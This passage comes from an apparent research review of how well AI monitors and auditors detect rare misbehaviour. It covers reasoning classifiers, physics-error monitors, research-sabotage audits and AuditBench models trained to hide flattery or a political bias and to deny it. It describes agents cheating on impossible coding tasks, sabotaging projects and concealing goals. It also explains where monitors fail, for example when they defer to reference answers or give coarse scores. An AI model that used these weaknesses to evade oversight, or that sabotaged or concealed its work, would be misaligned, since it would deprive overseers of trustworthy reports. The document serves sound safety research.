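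The larger model's gain of 33 percentage points in recall, with false positives still below 1%, could come entirely from a looser threshold. Under the normal model, the smaller detector would separate the cases equally well if its true false-positive rate were about 0.05%, and a detector with that rate would more likely than not raise no false flags in a test of this size. Determining whether the larger model is better at separating the cases would take thousands more innocent sequences, or recall figures for both models at the same false-positive rate.

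Other model families in the same benchmark give clearer results, in both directions. Google's Gemma3-4B flagged nearly everything in four of the five subject areas, so at 8% prevalence its precision there was 8%, the same as picking sequences at random. The larger Gemma3-27B did better, catching 86% of unethical sequences with a false-positive rate of about 14%. OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters did slightly worse than the version with 20 billion, with an F1 score of 0.455 compared with 0.491.

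The specialised Qwen3Guard filters did not improve with size either. Their F1 scores were only 0.261 at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.175 at 4 billion and 0.222 at 8 billion. Training on openly harmful text apparently did not teach them to recognise harmful preparations.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 0.774, far better than the filters but below the 0.839 of Gemma3-27B, a smaller and newer model that received only a prompt.

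### How good are the strongest models?

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) tested more recent models on honest mistakes. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Language models labelled all 237 solutions, and physicists independently labelled 174 of them. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were clean and 107 contained at least one error. Eight monitors then read each solution, without being given the correct answer, and reported whether it contained an error.

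Finding mistakes in physics resembles the hardest auditing problems, because the monitor has to judge whether an argument holds up without knowing the right conclusion, although such mistakes are not misbehaviour.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 1.1 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 62% | 1.1 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 26% | 1.3 | 0.54 |
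| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 46% | 1.4 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 2.6 | 0.64 |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 10% | 3.9 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 4.3 | 0.82 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 19 | 0.90 |

A ranking by recall would put DeepSeek-V4 Flash first, although it flagged almost every solution and ordered them no better than chance. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make the cleanest comparison. Their false-positive rates are nearly equal, but Gemini caught 77% of the flawed solutions and Grok 43%, a difference that a shifted threshold can't explain. Fable 5, a frontier model from Anthropic, also beat Grok on both measures. (Kimi K3 ran with a low reasoning setting to save money, so its row may understate what it can do.)

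Better models can therefore be much better detectors. Size alone does not explain the advantage, since two older models with 70 billion parameters or more were close to chance. The table also does not show how much of the advantage comes from size rather than newer training, better training data or more reasoning before the verdict.

Even Fable 5 falls well short of what detecting rare misbehaviour requires. With its ratio of 19, about 16% of its flags would be correct at 1% prevalence and 2% at 0.1%. It wrongly flagged about five clean solutions, too few to show how it would perform at a 1% false positive rate. Under the normal model, its recall at that rate would be between 30% and 50%, depending on whether the calculation starts from its AUROC or its operating point.

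Performance also depended on whether the error made the final answer wrong. It did in 83 of the flawed solutions, and a monitor that could solve the problem itself might notice the wrong answer. The other 24 reached the right answer despite a false step. When Yeadon and colleagues looked only at solutions with correct answers, the average of recall and the true-negative rate across the eight monitors was 0.586, where 0.5 is chance. Most of those 24 errors were minor, such as a slip that the solution later repaired, and only two undermined the argument for the answer. Still, the low score is discouraging for auditors who hope to find a bad process behind a plausible result.

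### Does any model meet a practical standard?

*PreAct-Bench* requires a useful monitor to miss no more than 25% of unethical sequences, and at least 70% of its flags must be correct at 8% prevalence. None of the seven models in the benchmark's main comparison met both requirements. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of unethical sequences, but just 35% of its flags were correct. Qwen3-30B came close, missing 27% with 89% of its flags correct. GPT-5.4 missed 31% and made no false flags.

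GPT-5.4's failure reflects its threshold more than its ability. A monitor that catches 75% of unethical sequences can wrongly flag up to 2.8% of innocent ones and still meet the precision requirement. GPT-5.4 fell six percentage points short on recall but wrongly flagged no innocent sequences. The monitors gave suspicion scores from 0 to 100, so a lower threshold might have been enough for it to pass. GPT-5.4 also clearly improved on GPT-4o, which caught 39% of unethical sequences and wrongly flagged about 1% of innocent ones. Within single subject areas, GPT-5.4 passed on academic tasks and Qwen3-30B passed on academic and legal ones.

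The 8% figure is generous. *PreAct-Bench* takes it from studies of malicious requests by chatbot users and acknowledges that models themselves may misbehave at a different rate. At 0.1% prevalence, meeting the same bar would require a false-positive rate of about 0.03% or lower. GPT-5.4 flagged none of the 500 or more innocent sequences, so by the rule of three its false-positive rate is probably below 0.6%. If it were 0.6%, about 10% of the model's flags would be correct at 0.1% prevalence. Its true false-positive rate could be much lower, but the test is too small to show that.

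The innocent sequences are also synthetic. GPT-5-mini wrote both versions of each task, and a real agent's innocent work may contain more odd but harmless steps. A false-positive rate of zero on these orderly plans is therefore weak evidence about the rate on messy transcripts.

### Can detectors keep pace with the models they watch?

The main reason for optimism is that developers can also use each new model as a detector. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the three models that wrote the physics solutions and also the second-best monitor, while the older open-weight models were nearly useless on the same material. This suggests that a company should upgrade its detector whenever it upgrades the system it monitors, but it does not show that upgrading is enough. All three models that wrote solutions were frontier models, so the experiment did not test whether stronger models make errors that are harder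 to find.

An unchanged detector can become less accurate when it has to check material newer than its training data. In the main citation test, nearly all the genuine papers were from 2021 to 2023. When Kim and colleagues instead used 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 76%. Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged between 60% and 89% of the newer papers, apparently because they treated unfamiliar papers as fake. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which had more recent training data, stayed at 7% and 12%. They may have better judgement, or they may have seen those papers in training, in which case they will lose their advantage on papers published later. A monitor of coding agents could have the same problem with software libraries released after its training.

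More capable monitors are not necessarily more robust to bad information. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the monitors solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were known to be correct. The share that Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged fell from 84% to 27%, and the share that Fable 5 flagged fell from 83% to 19%. Both then caught a smaller share than the weakest monitor did without a reference answer. Trusting a reference answer is reasonable if it is usually right, but 16 of the 99 exam questions that the researchers checked closely had a faulty reference answer. An AI monitor that is given the expected result of an experiment could likewise overlook bad work that produces that result.

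A commercial model can also change while its name stays the same. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine citations in the main test, and in September it wrongly flagged 15.4%. Kim and colleagues attribute the change to drift in the hosted service they used to access the model. If its recall was the same in both months, its precision at 2% prevalence would have fallen from about 20% to 11%. In a separate test with four models, rewording the prompt changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models barely changed.

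Published comparisons are therefore more useful for choosing a model than for predicting its false-positive rate in use. An operator has to measure that rate on innocent cases from its own traffic, and measure it again whenever the prompt or the model changes.

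## Does reasoning before the verdict help at low false-positive rates?

In the most direct tests so far, which used chat messages and short factual answers, reasoning before the verdict did not help at low false-positive rates. Models that reasoned first were usually right more often overall, but they caught fewer bad cases when the threshold was strict enough to flag at most 1% of innocent ones. Some evidence suggests that more reasoning helps monitors that read the work of AI agents, but that benefit was not measured at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

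### Higher accuracy, lower recall

Chegini and colleagues compared eleven models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on two tasks. In safety detection, the model classified a user's prompt or an AI's reply as harmful or not. In hallucination detection, it was given a question, some source text and an answer, and classified whether the source text supported the answer. Some were ordinary chat models that wrote explanations only when prompted, and others produced long reasoning by default. One Llama model had extra training for safety detection, and the two Lynx models had extra training for hallucination detection.

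The score in both modes was the probability of the "bad" verdict word. The table shows some of the results, averaged over nine test collections for safety and six for hallucinations. "Direct" means without reasoning.

| Detector and task | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, direct | Recall at 1% false positives, reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B, safety | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
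| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B), safety | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, safety | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucinations | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| Lynx-70B, hallucinations | 76.4% | 86.5% | 56.0% | 52.7% |
| K2-Think, hallucinations | 83.1% | 85.7% | 54.4% | 53.3% |

The full results contain 19 such averages. Reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of them and lowered recall at 1% false positives in all 19, by between 1 and 26 percentage points. (For one of the six hallucination collections, the low-false-positive results for Lynx-70B are identical to those for Lynx-8B, which looks like a copying error, so the 70B average may be slightly off.)

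On safety, reasoning lowered recall at 1% false positives by 18 to 26 points for the fine-tuned model and the three models that reason by default, but by only about 2 points for two of the five ordinary chat models. Training on examples of reasoning seems to have made the problem worse. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model caught 29.5% of harmful text with reasoning and 31.8% without it. After fine-tuning, it caught 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

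On XSTest, a collection designed to expose excessive caution, the fine-tuned model caught 78% of harmful replies at 1% false positives without reasoning, but none with reasoning (the result mentioned earlier).

Detection is not good enough for rare misbehaviour, with or without reasoning. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is harmful and the fine-tuned model classifies a million cases. At a 1% false-positive rate, it raises about 10,000 false alarms either way. Without reasoning, it finds 400 of the 1,000 harmful cases, so precision is 3.8% and a reviewer would have to check about 26 flags for each harmful case found. With reasoning, it finds only 138, which lowers precision to 1.4% and raises the number of flags to about 73.

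A stricter threshold widens the gap. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, recall is 19.8% without reasoning and 3.7% with it, and precision is 17% and 3.6% respectively. These figures are fragile because in any collection with fewer than 1,000 innocent cases, the threshold has to be above all of them, so a single odd case can determine the result.

### How reasoning produces confident errors

When the fine-tuned safety model reasoned, most of its scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones. Without reasoning, more of its scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and its errors tended to be less confident.

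In an invented example, the threshold may flag at most ten of 1,000 innocent cases. A direct classifier scores 100 innocent cases above 0.5, but most of those score 0.6 or 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes 90 of these errors and still flags the clearly harmful cases, which score 0.9 or above. A reasoning classifier scores only 60 innocent cases above 0.5, so it is more accurate at that threshold. But nearly all 60 score above 0.99, mixed in with the harmful cases. Removing 50 of them requires a threshold so high that it also removes most of the harmful cases.

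Recall at 1% false positives falls because reasoning changes the order of the cases, ranking some innocent ones above many of the harmful ones. If reasoning only made the scores more extreme and kept the order the same, recall would not change.

To see how this happens, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token (a word or part of a word) and measured the probability of the verdict at that point. For one safe message, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave "unsafe" a 9% probability at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. The average probability across all the cases that the models wrongly flagged also rose steadily during the reasoning.

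That average is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes only cases that ended up flagged. Those cases had to finish with high scores, so some of the rise would appear even if reasoning raised and lowered scores at random. The fall in recall is better evidence because it comes from all the cases.

Reasoning also corrects many errors. On the safety collections, the same Llama model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts when it answered directly. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 others, which left 453 false alarms. Part of this improvement came from flagging less overall. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.7% even though false alarms fell, so the model also missed more harmful text. The errors that remain after reasoning cause the trouble at low false-positive rates, because a higher threshold no longer removes them.

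Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found a similar effect in models that grade other models' answers. Each judge gave a score from 1 to 9, and the researchers looked at the probability of every possible score as well as the most likely one. When GPT-4o explained itself before scoring, the standard deviation of this distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this to the model committing to one line of reasoning and losing its initial uncertainty.

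That uncertainty was useful. When the researchers used the average of the possible scores, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one answer at a time, picked the better answer 79.3% of the time without reasoning and 72.7% with it. Reasoning usually helped when the judge was given both answers and only had to name the better one. But a misbehaviour monitor normally scores one case at a time, the setting where reasoning did worse.

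Some of the confident errors may be mistakes in the labels. If a test collection labels a harmful reply as safe, a model that reasons correctly will give it a high score, and the test will count a false alarm. At a 1% false-positive rate, a collection with 500 cases labelled innocent allows only five false alarms, so six wrong labels could determine the threshold. Finding out how much of the loss comes from wrong labels would require rereading the highest-scoring cases labelled innocent.

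### When reasoning does help

On CovidQA, a hallucination dataset about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers at a 1% false-positive rate with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Chegini and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's low false-alarm rate on this dataset. With reasoning, it flagged only 2.4% of the good answers at its default threshold, so a stricter threshold had to remove only a few confident errors to reach 1%. K2-Think and DeepSeek-R1 improved by similar amounts on CovidQA.

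Whether reasoning helped Lynx-8B on CovidQA depended on the target false-positive rate. The model's default rate was 4.2%. At 3% false positives, it caught 93.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 75.0% without. At 1%, it caught 57.4% with reasoning and 68.8% without.

Reasoning can raise accuracy without improving recall at a 1% false-positive rate. On DROP, a set of reading questions that often require counting or arithmetic, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 54.7%, barely better than guessing, to 80.4%. But the model still flagged 31% of good answers, and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 7.0% to 6.4%.

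Reasoning can help even when a model's default false-positive rate is well above the target. On FinanceBench, which asks about company finances, QwQ-32B's default rate was 12.4% with reasoning, yet its recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 10.2% to 15.8%. But if reasoning helps mainly when the default rate is already close to the target, as the CovidQA result suggests, a detector that needs a rate of 0.03% would have to make confident errors on only a few innocent cases in 10,000.

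### Asking a model how sure it is

An operator who can't see the probability a model assigns to its verdict word has to ask the model for a confidence score. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B give a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, then scored the same safety cases once with that confidence and once with the probability of the verdict word.

| Recall at 1% false positives | Direct | Reasoning |
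|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of the verdict word | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Confidence stated by the model | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning helped when the score was the model's stated confidence, but the best result still came from using the probability of the verdict word without reasoning. Stated confidence gave zero recall on five of the nine collections without reasoning, and on four with it.

The two scores usually put cases in a similar order, with average rank correlations above 0.8. Stated confidence fails at strict thresholds because models use only a few values. If 3% of innocent cases and half the harmful ones get the top score, the strictest threshold that flags anything will flag 3% of innocent cases, so the operator can't limit false positives to 1% without flagging nothing.

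This also happens with much newer models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested monitors on AI agents carrying out sabotage. One monitor, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, reasoned at a low effort setting before giving a score. It gave the maximum of 100 so often that, for some agents, no threshold produced a low false-positive rate. Such a monitor may be very good at telling sabotage from honest work, but its scores are too coarse for an operator to trade recall for fewer false alarms.

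The prompt also matters. In the main experiment, QwQ-32B reasoned before its verdict, and the probability of the verdict word served as the score. It caught 8.1% of harmful text at a 1% false-positive rate. With the same kind of score, it caught 16.8% in the confidence experiment, where the main difference was that the prompt also asked the model for its confidence.

### Two partial remedies

Chegini and colleagues ran the model with and without reasoning and averaged the two scores. An innocent case then gets a very high average only if it scores very high in both modes. On CovidQA, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives from 70.6% with reasoning alone to 79.2%. Across the hallucination collections, the average roughly matched or beat the better mode on both accuracy and recall.

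Averaging helped less on safety. For the five ordinary chat models, it changed recall at 1% false positives by between −3 and +1 percentage points relative to the direct mode. Qwen2.5-32B dropped from 36.1% to 33.0%, and Qwen2.5-14B rose from 32.6% to 33.9%. Averaging avoids most of the harm from reasoning, but on safety it is hardly better than leaving reasoning out, and it takes more compute than either mode alone.

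The other remedy was to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least, say, 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, this instruction raised recall at 1% false positives from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B with reasoning, and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction must have changed how the models ranked the cases, not only how many they flagged, because flagging fewer cases would not change recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Perhaps it led the models to consider innocent explanations before reaching a verdict. The instruction made less difference without reasoning, but the models still did better overall when they answered directly.

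Neither larger models nor added reasoning comes close to solving the base-rate problem. When 0.1% of cases are misbehaviour, even a detector with 55% recall at a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of only about 5%.

### Safety classifiers that reason

The Apple study fine-tuned its model on GuardReasoner's training data. GuardReasoner is a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) used the same 127,465 training examples to test whether the reasoning was necessary. He trained one copy of a small Llama model to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and another to write only the verdict. Their F1 scores were almost identical, at 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. With T5, an older type of language model, reasoning lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97.

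Na also measured recall at 1% false positives. A classifier with 395 million parameters, which reads the text once and outputs only a label, caught 44.8% of harmful text, while a reasoning classifier caught 10.1%. This resembles the Apple result of 40.0% and 13.8%, but it is not a clean replication because the two classifiers also differed in design and original training. The gap therefore can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Na's closely matched comparison used F1, and reasoning made no difference to that score.

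In the Apple study, the probability of a wrong verdict rose as the model reasoned, whereas Na concludes that the model has effectively settled on a verdict before it starts reasoning and that the reasoning only justifies it. When he sampled new reasoning for the same text several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for only about 5% of texts. He also trained a probe to read the verdict from the model's internal activations, and its average confidence that a text was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end.

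Both accounts could be partly right. The average score over many texts can stay flat while the scores of a few innocent texts rise sharply, and those few determine recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The probe and the verdict-word probability also measure different things. If Na is right, averaging over several samples of reasoning would help little, because the samples nearly always lead to the same verdict.

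Newer safety classifiers are designed to keep the benefits of reasoning without writing it out. *RealGuard* (2026) replaces written reasoning with a short series of internal computations, which cuts reasoning tokens by a factor of 82 to 167. On WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts designed to get around safety training, its 8-billion-parameter version reached an F1 score of 95.65, compared with 88.47 for an earlier classifier of the same type. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) has the model compare a safe and an unsafe reading of the text internally. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, this method produced fewer false alarms than ARBITER, a classifier that writes out its reasoning.

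These are useful gains in speed and accuracy, but neither F1 nor a false-positive rate at one threshold measures how many harmful cases would still be flagged at 0.1% false positives. The fine-tuned model in the Apple study looked better with reasoning until the researchers tightened the threshold.

### Does the difficulty of the task matter?

Reasoning may fail to help with safety labels because the task is too simple. Na found that a linear boundary in his small classifier's internal representation separated harmful from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.926. He expects reasoning to be more useful when the verdict depends on several steps, such as applying a complicated policy or looking something up.

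Results from other classification tasks give this idea some support. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) compared models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning improved F1 in 12 of 14 comparisons on a dataset with many emotion categories, but in only 6 of 14 on Amazon reviews and 9 of 14 on film reviews. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models on recognising attempts to manipulate a chatbot, and every model scored a lower F1 with reasoning. But the models had only a small reasoning budget, and the study compared them at a single threshold.

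More capable models may also make better use of reasoning. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), models sorted 1,500 astronomical alerts into five classes. Reasoning raised accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model. Among the models that benefited, more capable ones gained more. The Apple experiments stopped at 70 billion parameters and used models from 2025 or earlier, so reasoning may help current frontier models more than those results suggest. But in the Apple study, accuracy rose by up to 11 points while recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell, so the accuracy gains in *AstroAlertBench* do not show that reasoning helps at low false-positive rates.

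### Are reasoning models overconfident?

Much of the research on confidence in reasoning models is about calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

Results on how reasoning affects calibration are mixed but lean towards overconfidence. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets consistently made the models more overconfident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions models got wrong at every level of reasoning, going from low to high reasoning raised calibration error by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 for Claude. *Do Large Language Models Know What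 They Don't Know?* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting was worse calibrated than simpler models on prediction-market questions.

By contrast, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence on problems with several correct solutions, where a model can be too confident that it has found them all. Models that reasoned at length also became less confident as the problems got harder.

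These studies bear only indirectly on rare misbehaviour, because a detector can be badly calibrated and still rank cases perfectly. If every bad case scores 0.99 and every innocent one 0.95, the innocent scores are far too high, but a threshold of 0.97 still separates the groups without error. Overconfidence reduces recall at low false-positive rates only when it makes some innocent cases score higher than bad ones. The usual calibration error does not measure whether this happens.

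Better evidence may help more than longer reasoning. In the study by Lacombe and colleagues, models that reasoned without searching for evidence matched the experts' confidence 48.7% of the time, while a system that could search did so 89.3% of the time. But in the citation test described earlier, database lookups both helped GPT-5.1 catch more false references and caused more false alarms on genuine ones.

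### Monitors that read an agent's work

A monitor of AI agents may have to connect an edit made at one step with a test result twenty steps later, which is closer to the kind of problem where reasoning should help. Guan and colleagues found that letting a weaker monitor reason for longer improved detection when it watched a stronger agent. Detection improved more steeply with longer reasoning when the monitor could also read the agent's chain of thought.

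The evaluations behind this result cover much more than harmful text. In some, the agent received impossible coding tasks, so passing the tests proved it had cheated. In others, the prompt included a hint or a user's opinion, and the monitor had to judge whether this had influenced the agent's answer. Others used mathematics and physics questions with known solution methods, and the monitor checked whether the agent's text showed one of them.

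Monitors also did much better when they saw only the agent's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and final answers, and longer chains of thought generally made detection easier. But only the experiments that varied the monitor's own reasoning address the same question as the Apple study.

The two studies can both be right, partly because they use different scores. Guan and colleagues multiply recall by the true-negative rate. Lynx-8B's hallucination results show that reasoning can raise this product without raising recall at 1% false positives.

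| False-positive rate | Recall, direct | Recall, reasoning | Product, direct | Product, reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 46.5% | 35.4% | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 71.6% | 77.9% | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Reasoning appears to help when the two modes are compared at a 15% false-positive rate, but to hurt at 1%. Guan and colleagues did not set their monitors to a fixed false-positive rate and left that to future work. In most of their tests with clear-cut misbehaviour, low scores came mainly from false alarms rather than misses. Some of those alarms were arguably correct, because the monitor had flagged failed attempts to misbehave that were labelled innocent. The mathematics and physics tests have no innocent cases, so false alarms do not affect their scores.

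The researchers expect fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than in their tests. They also report anecdotally that false positives from similar monitors had not been a big bottleneck when they monitored internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This is encouraging, but they give no false-positive rate, and the anecdote does not show whether the monitors' reasoning was responsible.

Another difference is that the Apple experiments compared no reasoning with some, while the OpenAI experiments varied how much computation the monitor used. A monitor could lose its finely graded scores as soon as it starts to reason and still become more accurate as it reasons for longer.

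Giving a monitor the agent's chain of thought can also make it more lenient. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B judged whether answers were correct. On one set, it accepted 63.8% of answers when it saw only the answer and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. If the judge is treated as a detector of wrong answers, these figures imply that its recall fell from 43% to 9% and its false-positive rate from 24% to about 1%.

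The ratio of recall to false-positive rate therefore rose from about 2 to 8, even though the judge became less accurate. Its accuracy fell because it accepted almost every answer in a set where nearly two-thirds were wrong. If only one answer in 1,000 were wrong, the lenient judge would have higher precision, though it would miss nine-tenths of the errors. The 1% false-positive rate is based on very few answers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

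To find out whether reasoning helps an agent monitor at low false-positive rates, researchers would have to run the same monitor on the same transcripts with no reasoning, short reasoning and long reasoning, then compare recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate. They would need scores fine enough to set that threshold, so a monitor that gives every suspicious case a score of 100 wouldn't work. They would also need many innocent transcripts, because even with 10,000, the threshold would depend on about ten of the highest-scoring ones.

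## Can AI auditors find misbehaviour that looks like ordinary work?

The best AI auditors probably find misbehaviour that looks like ordinary work more often than people do, but they miss most of it and are poor at telling a sabotaged research project from an honest one. Auditing a whole model is more promising than auditing a single project, because an auditor can test the same model thousands of times.

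### Auditing a single research project

The sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues compares people and AI models on the same ten honest and twelve sabotaged projects. People completed 104 audits, and their results were compatible with guessing. Nine AI models each audited every project twice, once with each of two sets of instructions, which gave 44 reports per model.

The sabotaged projects contained 33 planted flaws, and auditors could make five guesses per project about what was wrong. Graders gave one point for fully identifying a flaw, half a point for partly identifying it and nothing for a miss. The table compares human auditors with three of the strongest models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

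| Auditor | AUROC | Identification score | Flaws fully identified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People with AI assistance | 0.59 | 21.9% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 31.8% | 27.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 32.6% | 25.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 37.1% | 31.8% |

The models' lead over people is uncertain. Astra's AUROC was 0.15 higher (95% interval −0.11 to 0.39), and Fable 5.1's identification score was 15 percentage points higher (−2 to 32). The intervals for all three models include zero on both measures. One researcher made all twelve sabotaged projects, so the results may partly reflect that person's habits.

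Most of the conditions favoured the human auditors. They could rerun experiments, they received two AI-written audits of each project, and they learned the right answer after every audit. The AI auditors could read the project's files but not run experiments, and they might do better if they could. However, the human auditors could use only AI assistants released by June 2026, which excluded Astra and Fable 5.1, so the study does not show how well a person would do with the newest models.

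Shenoy and colleagues developed the AI auditors' instructions using four of the ten research questions, which could have inflated the models' scores. On the other six, the models still outperformed people, with an AUROC of 0.79 for Fable 5.1 and 0.75 for Astra, compared with 0.51 for people.

### Finding a flaw and recognising sabotage

Results varied widely between auditor models. Seventeen of the planted flaws were major, meaning someone had to correct them to recover the project's main conclusion. On these, a single report scored 44% on average for both Fable 5.1 and Sol, 13% for the older GPT-5.4, and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. People scored 25%.

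Across the nine models, identification scores correlated at 0.84 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general model ability. AUROC correlated less strongly with the index, at 0.59. As models become more capable, they may therefore improve faster at finding flaws than at judging whether the flaws are deliberate, although nine related models are too few to establish this.

Honest research has flaws too, so finding one does not settle whether a project was sabotaged. How much sabotage changed a project's conclusions had almost no correlation (0.10) with how suspicious people were.

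An auditor can also rightly suspect sabotage without finding the flaw. In the two attacks that the saboteur rated hardest to detect, no person or AI model identified any planted flaw, even partly. Yet people's AUROC on these two was 0.75, higher than on the full set. With only two attacks, this could easily be chance.

Auditors also suggested many flaws that nobody had planted. In the sabotaged projects, about 25% of people's suggestions and 18% of the AI models' suggestions matched a planted flaw. Some of the others may have been honest mistakes worth fixing, but a team repairing the project would have to check every suggestion. The auditors' confidence did little to show which suggestions were right, with a median of 30% for those that matched a planted flaw and 20% for those that did not.

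Combining reports identified more of the flaws. Taking the better of Fable 5.1's two results for each flaw raised its score from 37.1% to 45.5%, and combining all the human audits of each project gave 47.0%. Three 30-minute reports by different people together scored 39% on major flaws, compared with 25% for one 90-minute report. But these scores are achievable only if somebody can pick out the correct suggestions. Even all the human and AI reports combined did not fully identify 13 of the 33 flaws.

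### What these scores mean when sabotage is rare

If 1% of 10,000 projects were sabotaged, the human auditors would flag about 55 of the 100 sabotaged projects and 3,435 honest ones, which gives the 1.6% precision mentioned earlier.

The study reports only AUROC for the AI auditors, but the normal model used earlier gives a rough estimate of their detection and false-positive rates. With an AUROC of 0.74, Astra could catch half the sabotaged projects while wrongly flagging about 18% of the honest ones. If 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 3% of its flags would be correct. A threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of honest projects would raise that share to about 7%, but Astra would then catch just 8% of the sabotage.

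More detailed reporting would not have settled the question, because each model wrote only 20 reports on honest projects. A single false flag would give a model a false-positive rate of 5%. Shenoy and colleagues say that the current AUROC is too low for settings where sabotage is rarer.

### Auditing a whole model

An auditor that investigates a whole model can ask it questions, give it tasks and repeat them under different conditions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing such auditors. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

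The auditing agent uses Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any guess describes the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each audited model with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model, averaging 51% across tools for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group future frontier models will resemble.

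Some tools that gave the agent extra evidence lowered its success rate. One provided summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had already held with the model, and success fell to 30.9%. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Another tool altered the model's internal activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and success fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a tool that reveals useful evidence when tested alone may not help an agent that has to draw a conclusion from it.

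All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the success rate is a kind of recall and doesn't show how often the auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one. The scoring also doesn't penalise wrong guesses, and a guess that misses the hidden behaviour may still describe a real quirk that Llama had before the extra training. Haiku 4.5 was the only auditor, so these results don't show how much a stronger one would help.

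Anthropic tested three auditing agents of its own in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The first looked for a hidden goal in a specially trained model and found it in 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. At a 13% success rate, only four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so the copies probably tended to fail in the same way, or some correct findings got lost when the researchers combined them. Anthropic had used this model while developing the agent, so both rates may be too high.

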